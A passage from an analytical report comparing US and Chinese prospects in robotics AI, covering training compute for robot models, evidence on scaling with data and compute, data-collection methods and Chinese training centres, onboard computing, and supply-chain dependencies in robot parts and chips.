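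Epoch AI leaves out the compute that developers spend on simulations or on generating training data. It also leaves out many models, including Gemini Robotics, because it could not estimate their compute to within a factor of about 30. When its survey ended in July 2025, training compute for robot models was growing about 4.5-fold a year. Epoch AI puts the growth for frontier language models at roughly fivefold, so the gap between the two was not closing.

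Some newer robot models still take relatively little computing power to train. The largest run in *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) took 9.5 × 10²² FLOP, not counting the ready-made image network it builds on. *FreshVLA* (2026) trained its models on one machine with eight Nvidia A100 chips. Most of the models in *EgoWAM* (2026) needed a single, cheaper chip for about two days per task. Even at full speed, that chip could perform only about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations in two days, roughly one eight-millionth of the number used to train Grok 4.

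Other new robots use far more compute under Epoch's counting rule. Yu and colleagues trained only a small action model, but their robot also draws on much of the training behind a 552-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. When GPT-6 Astra steers a robot arm directly, its entire training run counts, and the gap disappears. The 1% figure therefore describes these newer designs less well than the usual vision-language-action model (VLA), which is built on a small open model.

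Epoch explains the gap by noting that many of the strongest manipulation systems come from laboratories that also build much larger models, so these laboratories could have used more compute if it had helped. Robotics experts told Epoch's researchers that the main constraint was data. If that constraint eased, Epoch thinks a "compute overhang" could bring rapid progress, because the chips for much larger training runs already exist.

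### A rule for estimating training compute

Developers often estimate the compute for a training run with the formula

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes. A token is a small unit of input, such as part of a word or a patch of a picture. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model computes its output and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it.

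As an example, take the 270,000 hours of real manipulation data that the American company Generalist AI reported in 2025. Suppose the model sees ten pictures a second and turns each into 256 tokens. That is within the range of tens to a few hundred per picture given by Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026), in *Where Does a Robot Think*. The model then receives 2,560 tokens a second:

D = 270,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,560 tokens ≈ 2.5 × 10¹² tokens

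C = 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²³ FLOP

This is the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on one pass through the data. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40% of its peak speed, so 1,000 of them would finish in three days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $145,000.

With a million hours of data and a 70-billion-parameter model, D rises to 9.2 × 10¹² and C to about 4 × 10²⁴. That run would take 10,000 chips about eleven days and cost around $5 million. It would still use less than 1% of Grok 4's training compute, which would cost about $700 million on the same assumptions.

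The formula also shows how hard it would be to use a frontier model's training compute on today's robot data. To match Grok 4's compute with 270,000 hours of recordings, a developer would have to train a model with 33 trillion parameters, or make about 4,800 passes through the data with the 7-billion-parameter model. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports that language models gain rapidly less from repeated data after about four passes.

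### Where the rule misleads

Some of the formula's errors are technical. It assumes that every parameter handles every token, as *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) points out, so it does not fit older image networks that apply the same parameters many times to one picture. It overstates the work for models like DeepSeek's, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. It also overstates the work when developers freeze a vision-language model, as Yu and colleagues did, because they can compute its outputs once, save them and train only the action model.

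The bigger problem is that the formula treats every token as equally useful. In a video of a robot arm reaching for a cup, frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, and the next hundred attempts may look much like the first. Shanghai AI Laboratory writes that much of a robot dataset therefore behaves like repeated data. If only a tenth of the tokens in the 270,000 hours were new, one pass would be more like ten passes over a dataset a tenth the size. Buying chips to make more passes would then help even less than the formula suggests.

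C also leaves out the cost of collecting the data. If one hour of recording costs $50 for the operator, the robot and the space, the 270,000 hours would cost $13.5 million, more than 90 times the computing bill. Free chips would save a developer about 1% of the total. The comparison is different for text, because the text on the internet already exists and is cheap to copy.

A model that predicts recorded movements more accurately does not always control a robot better. In one study cited by Shanghai AI Laboratory, the version of a model with the lowest prediction error did significantly worse at the task than another version saved during the same training run. More compute may therefore reduce prediction error without making the robot more useful.

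### What extra compute has bought so far

Early evidence was thin. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) reviewed 327 papers and found only one that varied compute. That paper supplied 24 curves, none going beyond 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Sartor and Thompson fitted each curve with a power law in which the failure rate, apart from a constant, falls in proportion to C^(−γ), where C is compute. The median γ was 0.105, which implies that halving failures takes about 740 times as much compute (2^(1/0.105)). By the same method, halving failures would take about 24 times as much data.

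The figure of 740 comes mostly from fine-tuning, in which developers adapt an existing model to a new task. Only four of the 24 curves are for pretraining, the broad training that comes before it. Their median γ was 0.242, so halving failures would take about 18 times the compute. But those four curves appear to be the ones Sartor and Thompson list for kitchen tasks, so the better result may be due to the tasks rather than pretraining.

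Zholus and colleagues, at Meta and the Canadian institute Mila, tested the effect of computing power much more thoroughly. They trained world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Each model predicts a compressed description of the next camera image from the robot's movements. To use the model, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. A program then tries many movements inside the model and picks those whose predicted result best matches the photograph.

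In simulated kitchens, new skills appeared as training compute rose:

| Skill | Approximate compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Moving the gripper to a chosen position | 10²⁰ |
| Doing the same while holding an object | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Reaching around an obstacle | 10²¹ |
| Pushing an object towards a target | 10²² |

Prediction error followed the curve

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

where E is the error that remains however much compute developers add, and the other constants set the curve's height and bend. Zholus and colleagues fitted the curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it then predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models closely. Their fitted constants put the error on real-robot recordings about 7% above the floor at 10²² FLOP, 2% at 10²³ and less than 1% at 10²⁴. On this dataset, then, a chip-rich laboratory would soon have little left to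 gain in prediction.

Larger models were still improving the robots' performance even though prediction error had nearly stopped falling. On a real arm, the largest model lifted objects in 50% of trials, compared with 30% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials but completed only 27% of pick-and-place trials. Training the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two during the last phase of training lowered E itself, and larger models began to beat smaller ones reliably at reaching around obstacles.

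Driving offers a test with much more data. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, 2025) trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of human driving recorded by Waymo's cars. The models predicted how the car and other road users would move. Prediction error and failures in simulated driving both fell as a power law in compute. The fall in failures matters because critics had often found that better prediction did not lead to better driving.

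The best model size grew with compute (C) as C^0.63, and the best amount of data as C^0.44. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore use a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as much data. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models for the same compute, which means they needed far more data for their size. The largest had 118 million parameters. Training it for one pass over all the examples would have taken at most about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6ND rule, less than a millionth of Grok 4's total.

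But Waymo's models received tidy lists of cars, roads and traffic lights rather than camera images, and their task didn't involve touching anything. A robot that learns to handle objects from raw video would probably need larger models. Baniodeh and colleagues also saw their curve begin to flatten, and suspected that limited and overlapping data was partly responsible.

*Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) separates the effect of data from that of compute more directly, by keeping the compute budget fixed while increasing the training data from 200 to 3,000 hours. Success on unfamiliar tasks with a real robot rose steadily with the logarithm of the hours, so more varied data helped without extra compute.

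### How chips could become the limit

Larger datasets will probably require larger models. Generalist AI reported that models with about a billion parameters stopped improving as data grew, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving. Training compute is proportional to model size times the amount of data, so ten times the data and a model ten times as large need a hundred times the compute. A training run of 10²³ FLOP would grow to 10²⁵ after one such increase and to 10²⁷, twice what Grok 4 used, after a second. Compute already limits some teams. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), which used up to 30,000 hours of training data, capped the length of each run to fit its compute budget.

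Video could make the data large enough to need those chips. *SWAM* (2026) trained a world model on up to about 90,000 hours of video, counting repeats, before teaching it real tasks. Without that pretraining, the robot failed every task. Training a general world model takes even more computing power. Bessemer Venture Partners, a venture capital firm, reports in *Can world models unlock general purpose robotics* that Nvidia used 10,000 H100 chips for three months to develop its Cosmos models. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, ten times Epoch's estimate for the largest Cosmos model. The rest presumably went to smaller models, data preparation and experiments.

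Cosmos also shows how much Epoch's 1% figure can leave out. Nvidia used Cosmos models to generate training data for its humanoid model GR00T N1, which has a listed total of 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest Cosmos model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over 20 times as much, but Epoch's method excludes it from the robot model's total. Nvidia can reuse Cosmos for many robots, so it would be wrong to count the full amount toward one of them, but someone still needed enough chips to train it.

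Simulation turns computing power into data even more directly. Nvidia produced 780,000 simulated movement sequences for GR00T N1 in 11 hours, equivalent in length to about 6,500 hours of human demonstrations. In another study described by Shanghai AI Laboratory, fewer than 1,600 simulated examples were as useful as 200 real ones on four tasks. If that ratio of about eight to one applied to Nvidia's data, the simulated sequences would be as useful as about 800 hours of real demonstrations. But the ratio came from tasks where the simulation closely matched the real set-up, and it would be worse for tasks that simulators model poorly, such as handling cloth.

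Companies disagree about which method will win. Epoch AI describes 1X as relying on video generation, Skild AI on massive simulation and Generalist AI on real recordings. If 1X or Skild is right, robot developers will need many more chips than they do now, and will have to compete for them with companies that run language models. There may be enough chips for both groups. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped American developers together probably used less than half.

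### Computing on the robot

A trained model also has to run every time the robot moves. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, the best chip for use on a robot, has about a tenth of the computing power of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip, according to Chiam and colleagues.

A humanoid's battery holds about 2 kilowatt-hours, enough for five hours if the robot draws 400 watts. Adding a data-centre chip, which draws another 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, would cut that to a little over an hour, and the chip also needs liquid cooling. Jetson Thor, a computer built for robots, draws 40 to 130 watts.

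World models need even more computing power. Even after a 38-fold speed-up, DreamZero needed two of Nvidia's GB200 data-centre chips to reach seven updates a second. On a Jetson Thor it would run at less than one update a second.

Some companies therefore keep the large model in a data centre and send the robot its movements over a network. Physical Intelligence runs its π0.7 model this way, on one H100 chip. Figure runs Helix entirely on the robot. Yu and colleagues' 552-billion-parameter system needs four H200 chips, but it takes only 1.9 times as long to produce a set of movements as a 2-billion-parameter version on one chip. On the real robot, each set took 384 milliseconds to arrive.

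Chiam and colleagues tested how many robots could share a B300, one of Nvidia's newest data-centre chips, while running DreamZero. Each reply from the model contained 1.6 seconds of movement, so the next had to arrive within that time. With seven robots, 99% of replies came within 1.16 seconds. The researchers had sped up the model without retraining it, and did not check how well the robots would perform. A robot that gets new instructions so rarely would react slowly if someone moved an object it was reaching for.

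Japan's target is 10 million AI-equipped robots. If all of them ran such a model at once, with seven robots per chip, they would need about 1.4 million B300s, which would draw 2 gigawatts. Ordinary VLAs would need far fewer chips, since one chip can process requests from many robots together. Robots with poor network connections would still have to carry their own computers.

### What more chips would do for a country

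If real-world data remains the main limit, a country gains little in robotics from having six times as many chips. The training run in the first example takes 1,000 H100s for three days, and a Chinese company without H100s could use a larger number of weaker chips. American laboratories could still try more designs in parallel, which matters when nobody knows which design is best. Leaked methods and slow physical tests would limit that advantage.

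A sudden end to the data shortage would favour whoever could start a much larger training run first, but Chinese companies also have far more compute than robot training now uses. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, trained GLM-4-Plus in 2024 with about 60 times the compute of GR00T N1.5. Chinese developers could therefore make robot models many times larger without building new data centres. American chips would become a clear advantage only once robot training needed more compute than the best-equipped Chinese companies could provide.

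If video and simulation largely replace real recordings, a country with more chips can produce more of its own training data. Sartor and Thompson's exponents give a rough idea of how much the extra compute would help. Suppose American developers used six times as much compute as Chinese ones, all else being equal. American robots would fail about 17% less often if the compute exponent γ were 0.105, and about 35% less often if it were 0.242. Where a Chinese robot failed in 20 of 100 attempts, an American one would fail in 17 or 13. At the same study's median exponent for data, China could make up the difference with two to seven times as much data. These exponents come from small experiments, so the calculation shows only that six times the compute need not make robots six times as reliable.

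The country with more data centres would have the largest advantage if good robots needed data-centre chips whenever they worked. Each additional robot would then use computing capacity, much as Heim's virtual employees do, and a country short of chips might have to leave robots idle or give them weaker models. It could rent capacity abroad, but its factories would then depend on a foreign supplier to keep their robots working. If small models on cheap onboard chips are good enough, the country with more data centres loses most of its advantage.

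## Who can collect the data robots learn from

For most robot developers, data is scarcer than chips, and supporters of the deployment argument expect deployed robots to supply it. China has by far the most robots. But some of the largest datasets don't come from robots. Generalist AI and Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and cars, have each used handheld or wearable devices to record more than 100,000 hours of people doing tasks. China's advantage in data therefore depends on how much robot data such recordings can replace.

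### Why there is no internet of robot actions

Language model developers could copy text that people had already written for one another. People had no similar reason to record how hard their fingers pressed while folding a shirt, so robot developers have to pay someone to perform each action in front of recording equipment. *The Robotics Data Gap* (An, 2026) puts the cost of a teleoperation rig at $50,000 to $150,000 and its output at fewer than 200 demonstrations per worker per day. An, who runs a robot data company, has an interest in governments treating such data as a priority.

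| Source | Cost per hour | Realism | Fit to a given robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High | Real objects, but slow movements | Exact for the robot used |
| Hand-held gripper | Low | Real objects at normal speed | Good for similar grippers, with no record of the arm |
| Worn camera | Lowest | Real scenes, no forces | Poor, since it records no robot commands |
| Simulation | Very low once built | Good for walking, weak for cloth and friction | Exact if the simulator models the robot well |
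| Robots at work | Low if the robot earns its keep | Fully real | Exact |

Teleoperation is slow. Chen, Baptista and Park (2026), in *China's Humanoid Robots Aren't Smart Enough to Take Your Job*, report that at a training centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, a novice may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement and an experienced operator 50. Operators usually can't feel what the robot touches. *GEN-1*, Generalist's April 2026 announcement of its model of the same name, also attributes the difficulty to delays and poor visibility. Operators' habits differ too, and a model may copy differences in speed that are irrelevant to the task. In *Mind to Hand* (2025), the Chinese robot maker Astribot reduces each recording to a few waypoints to remove these differences. It also stores how far the hand moved instead of the angle of every joint, so that robots with different arms can use the same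 data.

A person can collect data without a robot by using a hand-held copy of the robot's gripper with a camera attached. Software then works out the gripper's path. The person can feel the object and work at normal speed. But the path may include a reach that a particular robot can't make, and the data doesn't show how to balance or use five fingers.

Wearable cameras cost even less. According to An, the American company micro1 pays thousands of people in more than 50 countries $15 an hour to film household chores with iPhones strapped to their heads. At that rate, 270,000 hours would cost about $4 million in wages. But An argues that a phone records what a fold looks like and not the forces involved, so a model can't learn from the footage to tell a secure grip from a slip.

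An also argues that simulation can multiply real recordings but can't replace them, because engineers can't simulate friction that nobody has measured. This is less of a problem for walking. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a single controller on about 1,000 simulated humanoids, quadrupeds and six-legged robots, and it worked on real robots without further training. The evidence for hands is weaker. In *HandsOn* (2026), models that had learned a task only from simulated demonstrations picked up and carried objects with a real dexterous hand. The researchers present only a handful of recordings and report no success rate.

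### What more data has bought

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) contains one of the clearest tests of whether more hours of data make better robots. Xiaomi's researchers collected over 100,000 hours with hand-held grippers in homes, shops, offices and industrial sites, and used a VLM to label them all in about two weeks. Because their computing budget was limited, they used only about 20,000 of those hours in the test. They trained copies of a 5-billion-parameter model on different amounts of this data, then gave every copy the same further training, mostly on recordings from real robots. They tested the copies by having robots put away shoes, pack a bag and tidy a table and a sofa in places that were not in the training data.

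| Hours of hand-held data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

The hand-held recordings nearly tripled the success rate, but each extra hour helped less than the one before. Increasing the data from 2,500 to 20,000 hours cut the failure rate from 47% to 25%. If that trend continued, halving the failure rate would take about ten times as much data, and reaching 1% would take around 800 million hours. Two points are a weak basis for this forecast, and nobody has published the same test with all 100,000 hours. Doubling the model's size to 10 billion parameters raised the success rate only from 75% to 79%, and the researchers concluded that data was the main bottleneck.

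Adding recordings of the job a robot will do is a cheaper way to make it reliable. With fewer than ten hours of recordings per task on average, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 75% of trials on four new tasks, such as loading a washing machine. π0.5 succeeded in 40% with the same recordings.

Generalist found the same division of labour with far more data. Its GEN-0 model, described in Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* in November 2025, trained on 270,000 hours from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company trained versions on different shares of this data and adapted each to 16 sets of tasks. Their prediction errors followed the curve

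L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

where D is the number of recorded movements in the first round of training, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. Every doubling of D therefore cuts the error by the same percentage. More general data also raised success rates on real robots, in comparisons where the evaluators did not know which model they were watching. But the best results, up to 99%, came from models that had all the general data and more than 550 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves. Models with 5.6 hours of such recordings did worse.

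GEN-1 reduced that second requirement. Generalist expanded the general dataset to half a million hours, all from people wearing low-cost devices, and then used about one hour of robot data per task. On three tasks (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones), the average success rate was 19% with no general data, 64% with GEN-0 and 99% with GEN-1. The gain from 64% to 99% can't all be due to data, because GEN-1 also learns by trial and error and uses new methods for computing its movements. Generalist says the success rate is below 99% on some other tasks it has tried.

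These companies are reporting on their own products, and Generalist chose which tasks to show. Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) makes a more careful comparison, using much less data. The institute trained general models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, adapted them to individual tasks, and compared them with models trained from scratch on a single task. It ran 1,800 blind, randomised trials on real robots and about 47,000 in simulation, usually 200 for each task, model and set of conditions.

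In normal conditions, the adapted general model was clearly better than the single-task model on 3 of 16 simulated tasks it had seen in training, and clearly worse on one. When the researchers changed the conditions, it was clearly better on 10 and clearly worse on one. General training also let robots learn new tasks from fewer demonstrations. Without adaptation, however, the general model never clearly beat the single-task model on a real robot, and it was clearly worse in three of eight comparisons. A large general dataset therefore seems to help most when a robot's surroundings change, and less in a factory where they stay the same.

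### The cost of precision

Factory work often requires more precision than tidying a sofa. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how the need for data grows as the tolerance shrinks. In one of their simulated tasks, an arm pushes a square peg into a hole, with a clearance (P) of 4 to 10 millimetres. The number of demonstrations (N) needed for a given success rate followed

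log₂ N = m/(P − c) + n

where m and n depend on the success rate. As the clearance approaches c, the required data grows without limit. For the peg task, c was 2.35 millimetres. Their fitted constants give roughly these numbers:

| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 300,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 29 million |

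The largest numbers are extrapolations, since the researchers typically trained on a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations. But the pattern suggests that simply collecting more demonstrations is a poor way to reach high precision. Better equipment and cleaner demonstrations were more effective. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised c to 3.85 millimetres. Switching to a different demonstrator lowered it to 1.27. The original demonstrator, a computer program, made small corrections at the mouth of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time with 5 millimetres of clearance. The replacement pushed the peg straight in and succeeded half the time, but the researchers kept only its successes, which were easier to imitate.

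China's example of a suitable job for humanoid robots is plugging test connectors into battery packs, which requires positioning to within half a millimetre. None of the versions Xu and colleagues tested could reach that precision, so a robot built like theirs could not learn the job from demonstrations alone, however many a country collected. Real robots that have force sensors or practise by trial and error may do better.

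### State centres and private collectors

China had opened more than 70 training grounds for embodied AI by the end of June 2026, with over 40 more planned or under construction, according to People's Daily Online's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026). Most are in the regions around Shanghai, Beijing and the Pearl River Delta. Workers there steer robots through mock shops, homes and production lines. Some wear motion-capture suits and do housework themselves.

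The total output of these centres is hard to calculate. Xinhua's *In pics* (2026) describes a centre in Cixi, a manufacturing city in Zhejiang, where 40 robots can generate over 30,000 hours of data a year. That is about 750 hours per robot, or three hours per working day. At that rate, a rig that cost $50,000 to $150,000 and lasted three years would cost $22 to $67 per hour of data, excluding wages.

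Other centres count their data differently. One in Wuhan has 40 trainers and produces more than 20,000 "pieces of usable data" a day (Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026)), or about one per trainer per minute over an eight-hour day. An experienced operator in Liuzhou, who gets one usable movement in 50 attempts, would need 25,000 attempts a day to match that, so the two centres must mean different things by "usable". Beijing Municipal Government's *China's Largest Humanoid Robot Training Center Opens in Beijing* credits a 10,000-square-metre centre with over 6 million "data points" a year, which could be anything from single camera frames to complete tasks.

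More robots don't necessarily mean more data. When Reuters visited the Liuzhou centre in April, it had more than 100 humanoids, but a dozen people were steering only some of them.

Officials intend many of these centres to serve the whole industry. Beijing's government calls its data a "public data foundation", and Global Times' *China's first heterogenous humanoid robot training facility set to put into use* (2025) describes a Shanghai centre that trains many types of robot to enable large-scale data sharing. In Hangzhou, the founder of a robot company told Xinhua that firms used to spend tens of millions of yuan on training data to develop one application, and that companies moving into the city's centre could now get what they needed in one place. Liuzhou's centre aims to sell its data to factories instead, but its staff told Reuters that it depends on subsidies and has no clear path to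 profit, partly because data prices are low. Those low prices suggest that factories don't badly need the data.

Private companies do most of the data collection in the United States. By late 2025, Generalist was adding more than 10,000 hours of data a week. At that rate, it would collect about as much in a year as 17 centres like Cixi's. An reports that Scale AI, a data company, has recorded more than 100,000 hours in its San Francisco laboratories, and that DoorDash pays its couriers to record tasks. These companies keep their data to themselves, and An complains that the United States has no national strategy for collecting or sharing it.

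If all 70 Chinese training grounds matched Cixi's output, they would produce 2.1 million hours of data a year, four times Generalist's rate. That would give China a considerable lead in recordings from real robots, which would help most with complete humanoids and many-fingered hands, since data from hand-held grippers suits them poorly. The benefit would still depend on the centres using compatible formats and giving others access. More than 40 organisations drafted a Chinese industry standard for dataset quality, which was due to take effect on 1 November.

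### What 10,000 robots would record

The deployment flywheel could produce much more data than any training centre. If 10,000 robots each worked eight hours a day, they would log 80,000 hours of data daily, passing GEN-0's 270,000 hours in under four days and GEN-1's half million in just over six. Even at Cixi's rate of 750 hours per robot per year, they would pass GEN-0's total in about two weeks.

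China has few humanoids doing useful work. It shipped 23,000 in the first half of 2026, but fewer than 5% can do practical tasks on a production line, says Zhu Kai, who manages a training centre, in The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*. That leaves at most 1,150 robots, which would need about a month to log 270,000 hours. Zhu blames the shortage largely on a lack of good data, but most of the robots can't yet do the work that would produce it.

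Even if all 10,000 robots were working, most of their hours might add little useful training data. If they all plugged in battery connectors every 15 seconds, they would make 19 million attempts a day, nearly all alike. Generalist's dataset is valuable partly because it covers thousands of places and a huge range of activities. The company says quality and diversity matter more than volume, but its published comparison of eight datasets omits their sizes and shows differences in prediction error of at most about 5%.

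Most industrial robots already in factories produce even less useful training data. A welding arm's log contains the movements an engineer programmed, so a model that imitated them perfectly would only reproduce the program.

A robot controlled by a learned model has a related problem, because its successes mostly repeat what the model can already do. Its failures are more useful, especially if someone steps in and demonstrates the right movement. If 1% of the 80,000 daily hours contain such a failure, the fleet yields 800 useful hours a day and needs 11 months to reach 270,000. Generalist was already collecting over 1,400 hours a day without any robots at work. Its hours aren't equivalent to the fleet's, since people wearing devices don't make the robot's mistakes, but a fleet's advantage in volume could disappear once developers discard repetitive data.

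The recordings also have to reach the developer. Factories may not want to share video of their production lines, and different robots store their movements in different ways. A company that sells a robot outright also gets no continuing data from it, unlike one that rents robots out or charges for software, according to *Robots* (2026), a study of the industry by the investment firm Activant Capital. China's June 2026 deployment order may help, because it requires users and robot makers to agree in advance who owns the results.

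American companies have large fleets as well. Activant Capital mentions that Amazon has more than one million warehouse robots and that Simbe's robots have logged five million hours of autonomous operation. Simbe's total is ten times the size of GEN-1's dataset, but its robots scan shelves in shop aisles and never pick anything up.

### How much of the advantage remains

In the first, general stage of training, hand-held and wearable devices remove most of the advantage of having more robots. GEN-1 used no robot data at that stage, and Xiaomi's model used hand-held recordings. Making such recordings requires cheap devices, many people and a variety of places, which companies in both countries can get. Lower wages may make it cheaper in China, but American companies can hire abroad, as micro1 shows. These results also weaken An's argument that dexterous work requires expensive rigs, although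 they depend on special devices and don't show that phone video would be enough.

Developers still need robots in the second stage, when they adapt the model to a particular body. Xiaomi used more than 7,200 hours of its own robot recordings, which supplied 85% of the examples at that stage. A centre the size of Cixi's could record that many hours in three months. GEN-1 needed about an hour of recordings per task. A company can collect either amount with dozens of robots, so a country gains little from having hundreds of thousands.

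A large fleet becomes more valuable once robots work well and the remaining failures are rare. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours, developers need a million hours of operation to see it a hundred times. A fleet of 10,000 robots working eight hours a day would log those hours in less than two weeks, while 40 robots would take more than eight years. Engineers can stage faults they expect, but they learn about many others only from robots in use. China would benefit most at this stage if it had the most robots at work and their makers could get the recordings. It first needs robots good enough for customers to keep using, and the data for building those can come from people.

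## Which countries can cut off parts, magnets and chips

People wearing cheap devices can record much of the data that robots learn from, but a humanoid robot also needs magnets, gears and a computer. A few firms make most of the world's supply of some of these parts. China and the United States have both restricted trade in such goods since April 2025, and the restrictions give some evidence of which countries depend on which others.

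A large market share doesn't by itself let a country stop a rival's factories, because the rival may hold stock or have another supplier. Measured in months of normal output, the loss from a cut-off is roughly

L = T(1 − a) − I

where T is the number of months needed to replace the supplier, a is the share of its needs that the buyer can get elsewhere in the meantime, and I is the stock in months. A robot maker that needs a year to replace its gears, can buy 40% of them elsewhere and holds three months' stock loses about four months of output. With eight months' stock it loses nothing. A supplier of small, cheap parts therefore has little hold over a buyer who has had time to stockpile.

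### The parts of a humanoid

A robot joint usually contains a reducer, which is a gearbox that trades speed for turning force, and a motor with rare-earth magnets. Light harmonic reducers suit arms and necks, while heavier rotary vector (RV) reducers suit hips and legs. Joints that push in a straight line use a screw instead of a reducer.

China is strong in most of these parts but weaker in the most precise ones, according to *Embodied AI: China's ambitious path to transform its robotics industry* (2026), a paper from MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. The paper cites a Morgan Stanley count in which 63% of the key companies in the humanoid supply chain are Chinese, in large part because electric-car suppliers already make batteries, cameras and laser scanners that robots can use. The count weights all companies equally, so a maker of ordinary bearings counts as much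 as Nvidia.

MERICS also cites a Chinese industry ranking of competitiveness in key components, including motors, reducers, screws and sensors. Japan gets an A, China and Europe each get a B, and the United States gets a C. American companies get an A for computing modules and robot hands. The grades reflect one research group's judgement of overall competitiveness, not the power to cut off supplies. Europe and China share a grade, for instance, but each could withhold a part the other can't easily make, screws in Europe's case and magnets in China's.

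China Brief's October 2025 survey of suppliers, *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware*, gives market shares for many of the parts. Suppliers rarely publish how long a replacement would take, so the times below are rough estimates based on earlier substitutions and how hard each part is to make.

| Part | Leading makers | Most exposed to a cut-off | Rough time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
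| Rare-earth magnets | Chinese firms, about 90% | United States, Europe | Three years or more |
| Finger motors | Maxon (Swiss), Faulhaber (German) and Portescap (American), over 70% together | China | About a year |
| Harmonic reducers | Harmonic Drive Systems (Japanese) and Leaderdrive (Chinese) | Few buyers, while both firms sell | Months |
| RV reducers | Nabtesco (Japanese), about 60% | China, for the machines that make them | Several years |
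| Precision ball screws | Schaeffler (German), THK and NSK (Japanese), 90% of China's high-end market | China | Two to five years |
| Force sensors | ATI (American) and several Chinese firms | Few buyers | Months |
| Battery cells | Chinese firms, about three-quarters | United States, at large volumes | Months at today's volumes |
| Onboard computer | Nvidia (American) | China | About a year, with weaker chips |

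Some published market shares for harmonic reducers, a type of robot gear, can't all be right. China Brief gives Harmonic Drive Systems 85% of the world market in 2023 and Leaderdrive 15%, which leaves nothing for the smaller firms it also lists. It gives Harmonic Drive only 38% of the Chinese market in 2022. Even if Harmonic Drive made every sale outside China, it could reach 85% worldwide only if China bought less than a quarter of all harmonic reducers. The 85% figure is probably too high, because China installs more than half of the world's industrial robots, although some arrive with their gears already inside.

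A new supplier would need years to catch up. Leaderdrive started in 2011 and had 26% of the Chinese market by 2023. A robot maker that lost one of the two leading suppliers could instead turn to the other, if that supplier had spare capacity and its reducers fitted the joint. But a humanoid contains 20 to 30 reducers, so changing supplier can mean redesigning much of the body.

The chief scientist of Chietom, a Chinese maker of RV reducers, says that China already produces over 80% of RV reducers within its borders, a figure that may include Japanese-owned plants. But China imports around 90% of the equipment for making them, mostly from Japan. If Japan stopped selling this equipment, Chinese factories could keep using the machines they have and would face a shortage only when they tried to expand or replace worn-out ones.

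Screws are China's clearest weakness in hardware. In 2023, Chinese buyers imported four-fifths of their planetary roller screws, the type that delivers the most force for its size. Several Chinese firms now make them, but a good screw needs threads ground to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, which also requires precise machines. Designers can partly avoid the problem by using rotary joints with gears, as Unitree's G1 mainly does, whereas Tesla's Optimus uses roller screws in its linear joints. Without imported screws, Chinese companies could still build humanoids, though perhaps not the strongest designs.

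Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer listed Western force sensors among China's dependencies, but the evidence has changed quickly. China Brief also describes ATI as the world leader in sensors that measure force and twist in three directions, but reports that the Chinese firm Link-touch supplied over 70% of China's market for these sensors in humanoids in 2024 and shipped 70,000 of them in the first half of 2025. A humanoid typically needs at most four, one per wrist and ankle, and China made about 12,800 humanoids in all of 2025, so most of the 70,000 must have gone into stock or other machines. At that rate, Link-touch could still supply every Chinese humanoid. Foreign firms led by Japan's Tamagawa Seiki and Germany's Heidenhain still hold nearly half of the Chinese market for joint-position sensors, and American firms lead in touch sensors for fingertips.

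Batteries are a weaker Chinese chokepoint than China's majority share of world cell production suggests, because humanoids need few cells. A humanoid's 2-kilowatt-hour pack holds about a thirtieth as much energy as an electric car's. Ten thousand humanoids need 20 megawatt-hours of cells, which a factory producing 30 gigawatt-hours a year makes in about six hours. Korean and Japanese companies already run plants of that size in the United States, though they buy many of their raw materials from China.

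The greater problem for American robot makers is the cost of replacing many Chinese parts at once. In 2025, Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for Tesla's Optimus humanoid would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. The estimate implies that an American company can build a humanoid without Chinese suppliers, but that the parts would cost nearly three times as much.

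### Nvidia's hold on Chinese robot makers

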